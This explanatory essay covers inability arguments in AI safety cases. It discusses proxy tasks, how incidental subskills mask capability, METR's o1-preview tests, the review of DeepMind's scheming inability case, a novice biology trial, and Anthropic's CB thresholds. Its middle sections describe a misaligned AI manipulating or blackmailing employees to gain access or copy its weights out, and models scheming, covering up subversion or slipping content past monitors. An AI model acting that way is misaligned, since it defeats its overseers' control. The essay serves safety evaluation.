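If a model can't do something dangerous, its developer has a reason to think it is safe to release. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. An *inability argument* bases that case on what the system cannot do. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) contrasts inability arguments with arguments that restrictions such as monitoring would stop a capable system from causing harm, or that a capable system would behave well without them. An inability argument has to hold in any realistic setting, even if the model runs on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power.

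### From failed tasks to a safety claim

The standard argument that Clymer and colleagues describe has six premises:

- A *red team*, which looks for ways to misuse a system, has worked out how the model or its users could cause the harm if nothing restricted them.
- The team has designed *proxy tasks*, safe substitutes for the real thing, so that a model that can't do them can't carry out those plans either.
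- The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning on them.
- Fine-tuning reliably brings out any ability the model has at these tasks.
- The model will stay unable to do the tasks for as long as it is in use, even if it learns or its developer modifies it.
- The red team is nearly as good at finding harmful plans as the model and its users will be.

Failing a proxy task shows that a model couldn't help with a real attack only if the model lacks something that the real attack also needs and that nobody involved could supply. Usually this is the dangerous capability itself, since people and tools can often make up for incidental subskills. Suppose the task is to break into a copy of a company's network, and an agent finds a flaw and plans a workable attack but fails because it keeps mistyping commands. A human attacker could type the commands, so the model might still be able to help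 with a real attack.

Fine-tuning helps rule out incidental causes of failure, such as refusals or an unfamiliar answer format. Clymer and colleagues think the best way to do this is to train the model on correct demonstrations. If it still fails, that is strong evidence that it can't do the task using the demonstrated strategies, though another strategy might work. They consider failure after reinforcement learning weaker evidence.

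They also doubt that a red team will find the best scaffold for a task. So the developer has to argue either that better scaffolds won't make the model dangerous, or that someone will monitor progress and reassess the model when scaffolds improve.

#### A template for cyberattacks

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, apply this kind of argument to hacking. They break down the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk into specific *risk models*, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one, the model helps a technical non-expert find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice could, which is the next skill level up. They then choose proxy tasks, such as "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system. Finally, they specify how to run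 the tests and what result would support the claim.

Some evaluators look for the easiest harmful attacks, on the assumption that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This is reasonable if the same attacks are easy for models and people. But models' abilities are often uneven, so an attack that is hard for people may be easier for a model than one that people find easy.

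The template states the assumption behind each step, such as that the proxy tasks represent real attacks, as a separate claim that needs its own evidence. It also records *defeaters*, or reasons the argument might fail. "The model failed because of an incidental subskill" would be a defeater for almost any claim based on a proxy task.

Goemans and colleagues suggest several kinds of test, including fully automated runs and experiments in which people use the model's help. Comparing the results can help find the cause of a failure. If the model fails alone but a non-expert succeeds with its help, the person probably supplied what it lacked. When the risk model involves a non-expert, an automated test is weak evidence about what that person could do with the model's help, because the test leaves the person out.

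No one can write proxy tasks for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of, so for novel attacks the template relies on monitoring after release and a written procedure for revising the safety case.

### Arguing from one missing prerequisite

In an indirect inability argument, a developer infers that a model can't cause a harm because it lacks a skill that the harm requires. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) considers a system that manipulates an AI company's employees into weakening the company's control over it, for instance by persuading someone to give it more access or copy its weights to an outside server. The developer could argue directly that the model can't do this because it consistently fails tests of manipulation. The developer could also argue indirectly, by showing that the model lacks a prerequisite for manipulation: situational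 awareness (knowing what it is and what situation it is in), strategic planning or theory of mind.

The logic is sound if the skill is necessary. For example, a model that understands its target's beliefs well enough in only 2% of attempts can't succeed in more than 2% of them. The developer also doesn't have to explain why the model failed a complicated simulated attack.

But a skill may be necessary for some attacks and not others. A slow campaign to change a company's attitude to safety would probably take all three skills. Dassanayake and colleagues also describe a much simpler attack, blackmailing an employee with compromising information the system comes across. That might take very little planning. The setting can also supply a prerequisite. A prompt that tells the model where it is running and who will read its work gives it some of the situational awareness it would otherwise have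 to work out.

A model can also fail a test of the prerequisite for different reasons. It can fail a false-belief test because it lost track of the story, so the failure doesn't prove that it lacks theory of mind.

Testing several prerequisites strengthens the argument if the tests don't share a weakness. Suppose an evaluator is 90% confident that a model lacks each of three prerequisites, and errors in the three judgments are independent. The chance that the model lacks at least one is then 1 − 0.1³, or 99.9%. If poor elicitation could explain all three results, the chance may be little more than 90%.

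### Why the cause matters more when the stakes are high

Suppose two models each complete 3% of a set of dangerous tasks. The first cannot devise a workable plan, while the second usually can but loses track of what it has done. The second model is much closer to being dangerous, because a file for notes might fix its problem. The improvement could be large and sudden, as it was when GPT-6 Astra played the ARC-AGI-3 games with software that preserved its reasoning.

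A user can also get past such a barrier without a tool, by doing the part that the model does badly or passing it to another model. The developer's next model may remove the barrier too, because customers want models that use tools well, remember what they have done and finish long tasks. Developers work hard on many of the incidental subskills that make current models fail, even if nobody is trying to improve the dangerous capability.

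Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability that a system causes a catastrophe while it is in use. For a rough comparison, suppose evaluators are 95% sure that a model lacks the dangerous capability, which leaves a 5% chance that something incidental made it fail. If there is a 10% chance that someone removes that barrier, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if they do, the risk is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.1%, which is already at the limit. If the developer publishes the weights and the chance of removal rises to 80%, the risk is 0.8%.

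These probabilities are hypothetical, and nobody can estimate the real ones precisely. But a developer who is fairly sure why a model failed may know enough to decide what to fix, yet too little to decide whether a catastrophe is possible.

### Reasons to take failures at face value

A missing capability can prevent harm even if nobody intended it as a safeguard. A model that can't keep track of a long attack won't complete one, however well it understands hacking. This limitation may last for the few months that a decision covers if the developer runs the model on its own servers, controls its tools and can withdraw it. The argument from high stakes is mainly about what happens when something changes, so it is weaker if nothing relevant is likely to change.

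Failure on the whole task is also the most direct evidence about the tested system. Predictions from component tests depend on a capability graph that may be wrong. They can underestimate performance, as they did for Wan and colleagues' chains of web tasks, or overestimate it, as when a model knows two facts but fails to connect them. A test of the whole task covers both how the model combines the parts and any components the evaluator forgot to list.

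Dismissing every failure also causes problems. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that success on a task establishes a lower bound on what a system can do. If failure gave no evidence about what a system cannot do, no evaluation could be reassuring. Developers would have to restrict harmless models as tightly as dangerous ones, and could not tell which models most needed expensive safeguards. Officials might also stop taking warnings seriously if evaluators gave the same warning about every model.

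These replies are convincing for a short-term decision about a model that stays on its developer's servers. They are much weaker for a model with public weights, or for a forecast about the next model. In those last two cases, a failure should count for more if it persisted after the evaluators seriously tried to supply the missing component. If nobody tried, the failure shows only what that model could do with that set-up.

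### METR and o1-preview

In 2024 METR tested two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on multi-step tasks that agents carry out by themselves. METR found that the models did no better than the best public model it had evaluated, but said it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". According to OpenAI's *o1 system card*, that public model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and METR had six days with o1-preview after about a week with an earlier version.

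METR was cautious because of how the models failed. With a basic scaffold, they seemed to have trouble using tools and responding to feedback from their environment, but they were better than public models at writing code in one step, making sensible plans and suggesting corrections. This suggested that weakness in an incidental subskill was hiding stronger reasoning.

METR then built a scaffold in which the o1 models gave advice to other models. These agents did about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Changes tailored to o1-preview had smaller and mixed effects on other models, which suggests that the changes fixed a weakness particular to o1-preview rather than simply making the tasks easier. But the models receiving the advice also did some of the work, so the improved score measures the combination, not what o1-preview could have done alone with better tool use.

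Even after these changes, METR thought that only a small share of the failures reflected fundamental limits, and it expected more computation or a little fine-tuning to raise the scores further. An inability argument based on the original scores would have been weak, because METR had already raised them with a small amount of work. The original scores were still good evidence of what the models could do with a basic scaffold, which is how some users would have run them at first.

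### The review of Google DeepMind's case

In a published safety case, Google DeepMind argues that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. The company claims that such harm would require both basic situational awareness and the stealth of a top human, and argues from test results that the model lacks at least one.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) asked how much more likely the test results would be if the safety case's claims were true than if they were false. They found moderate support for the claim that the model doesn't reliably show stealth or awareness on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support for the broader claim that it lacks the stealth or awareness that would matter in actual use.

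Part of the reason is that other weaknesses could explain the failures. In one of the five stealth tests, the model has to break rules strategically over a long task, and Barrett and colleagues point out that it could fail because it is bad at planning, exploring or managing risk. They give more weight to two other tests, one that requires covering up a subversive act and one that requires getting forbidden content past a monitor. These measure stealth more directly, so failing them is better evidence that the model lacks it.

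The 11 tests of situational awareness also provide less evidence than 11 distinct tests would. Nine of them require the model to realise that it can't finish the task without changing a configuration file, and Barrett and colleagues count only about three distinct tests in the whole set. A model could also fail the tests because it gives up too soon or uses its tools badly.

They chose not to put numbers on these judgements because the probabilities would be too subjective. A hypothetical case still shows how much the overlap can matter. Suppose a model without situational awareness fails each test 95% of the time, and a model that has it still fails 75% of the time because it uses tools badly. An evaluator who starts 50% sure that the ability is missing should be 56% sure after one failure. Eleven independent failures would raise this to 93%, but three would raise it only to 67%. If poor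 tool use caused all three, even 67% would be too high, because the failures would not be independent.

The tests also mostly examined the model alone, in single sessions. In use, software might give it a memory, a description of its surroundings and a way to chain many actions together. Barrett and colleagues argue that such software could supply some of the missing awareness and even some of the missing stealth, since a series of harmless-looking steps may not alert a monitor.

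The review has its own limits. The team set out to show that the system was unsafe, had little contact with DeepMind, and could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on release or only as research. DeepMind had also acknowledged several of the problems, including that its tests might be too hard or too specific. The criticism shows that the failures are weaker evidence of inability than they first appear, but not that Gemini 2.5 Pro could scheme effectively.

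### Novices in a biology laboratory

Language models do better than experts on some written tests of biological knowledge and of planning and troubleshooting experiments. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial, with 153 participants, of whether this ability helps novices do laboratory work. Earlier hands-on studies were rare and typically had ten or fewer participants or covered only short tasks. In the trial, help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

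For those models and those novices, this is more direct evidence than any written test, but it doesn't identify the bottleneck. The models may have lacked knowledge that the written tests didn't cover. The novices may not have known what to ask, may have been unable to recognise and apply good advice, or may have understood what to do but lacked the manual skill.

Further groups of novices, each with one kind of help added, could separate these explanations.

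| Help added | What a large improvement would suggest |
|---|---|
| An experienced biologist questions the model for the novice | The novices were bad at getting useful answers from it |
| The novice receives instructions written by an expert | The model's advice, or the way novices asked for it, was the problem |
| A trained technician carries out the novice's instructions | Manual skill was the problem |

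The answer matters for safety because these barriers could disappear in different ways. If the novices asked poor questions, a newer model might remove the barrier by asking them the right questions, even if it had no more biological knowledge. If they lacked manual skill, improved written advice might change little, but the result would not be evidence that someone with laboratory training would fail too.

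The trial could also have missed a real effect. Suppose the two groups were equal in size and 10% of the unassisted novices would complete the tasks. The trial would then have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if the models' help raised the completion rate to about 27%. A smaller benefit could still matter if many people were trying. The models are more than a year old, so the result is weak evidence about what a novice could do with a current model.

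### Claude Mythos 5.2 and novel weapons

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2.

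Anthropic's judgements about earlier models in the series were already uncertain. It called its conclusion that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It concluded "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 also fell short of CB-2. It named rare expert talent as the factor that limits developing novel weapons.

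This target capability is a sensible choice for the scenario. A well-resourced team would already have laboratories, technicians and software, so it could make up for a model's poor tool use or memory. If a model fails an automated design task because it can't operate a program, the failure should provide almost no reassurance. Failing the task supports Anthropic's conclusion only if the model lacked the scientific judgement the team would need from it.

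The argument also assumes that a model would add to the danger mainly by replacing rare experts. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), accepts this as a reasonable primary scenario but worries about considering only it. For example, a model might make a team's existing experts much faster without being able to replace them.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Mowshowitz later agreed with the judgement about Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. If a model lacks a single component, acquiring it could produce such a jump, because the score on the full task might stay low until then.

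The effort of testing makes this worse. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* says Anthropic's earlier judgement depended on evaluations that take a lot of human work. The newest automated test for CB-2 that MCNAIR knew of had appeared in May 2026, with Claude Opus 4.8. If a test takes experts weeks, a developer can't easily repeat it after every change to a model or its tools. The developer could run quicker tests of single components more often, and these might give some warning.

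As well as relying on inability, Anthropic limited direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted users and put biological safeguards on the related Claude Fable 5.1. These measures reduce the harm that could result from being wrong about why a model failed, as long as the safeguards work.

### What a report of inability should state

A developer who cites a model's failure as evidence of safety should give enough detail for others to judge how long the barrier will last and who could remove it. The table shows what such a report might contain for a hypothetical model. Its combined scores are calculated on the assumption that the components work independently. A real report should measure the combined scores directly.

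| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The claim | Through the company's own service, the model can't help a technical non-expert break into industrial control software as successfully as a cybersecurity apprentice, who succeeds 40% of the time |
| The components tested | Finding a flaw (70%), writing code to exploit it (15%), operating tools (60%), keeping track of progress (80%); all together, 5% |
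| The bottleneck | Writing the code |
| Who could supply it | A skilled programmer or a specialised tool, but not the non-expert |
| The score with it supplied | 34%, or 70% if the user also operates the tools and keeps the records |
| The margin | About 30 points, because the non-expert could operate the tools and keep the records, which would raise the score to 10.5% |
| The expiry condition | A new model or scaffold, a public tool that writes such code, a score above 30% for writing the code, or six months |

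The margin starts from 10.5%, not the model's own score of 5%, because the claim is about a person and a model working together. The margin would disappear if the model's success at writing the code rose from 15% to about 57%, since 0.7 × 0.57 is 40%. Retesting at 30% would leave some time to act. If the claim also covered skilled programmers, there would be no margin, because the score with their help is 70%.

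Someone other than the developer should try to supply the missing component. Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators review a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. A team writing one would have good reason to look for the simplest tool or helper that makes the model succeed. If the team finds none after a serious attempt, the bottleneck is more likely to last.

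The report needs an expiry condition because a model can gain a missing capability without anyone intending it. Barrett and colleagues want a safety case to state how long it is valid and what behaviour would invalidate it, partly because developers are trying to improve many of the abilities the model must lack for the argument to hold. They note that if a model stays below an alert threshold, Google assumes that any models it develops before the next regular test will also fall short of the dangerous level. That assumption is reasonable when scores rise gradually, but not when a single weak component is holding them down.

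The report should therefore give both a date when the claim expires and the events that would end it early, such as the arrival of a tool that supplies the bottleneck skill. If the developer plans to publish the weights, it needs a new safety case first, because outsiders could then fine-tune the model or build their own scaffolds, and the developer could no longer withdraw the model.
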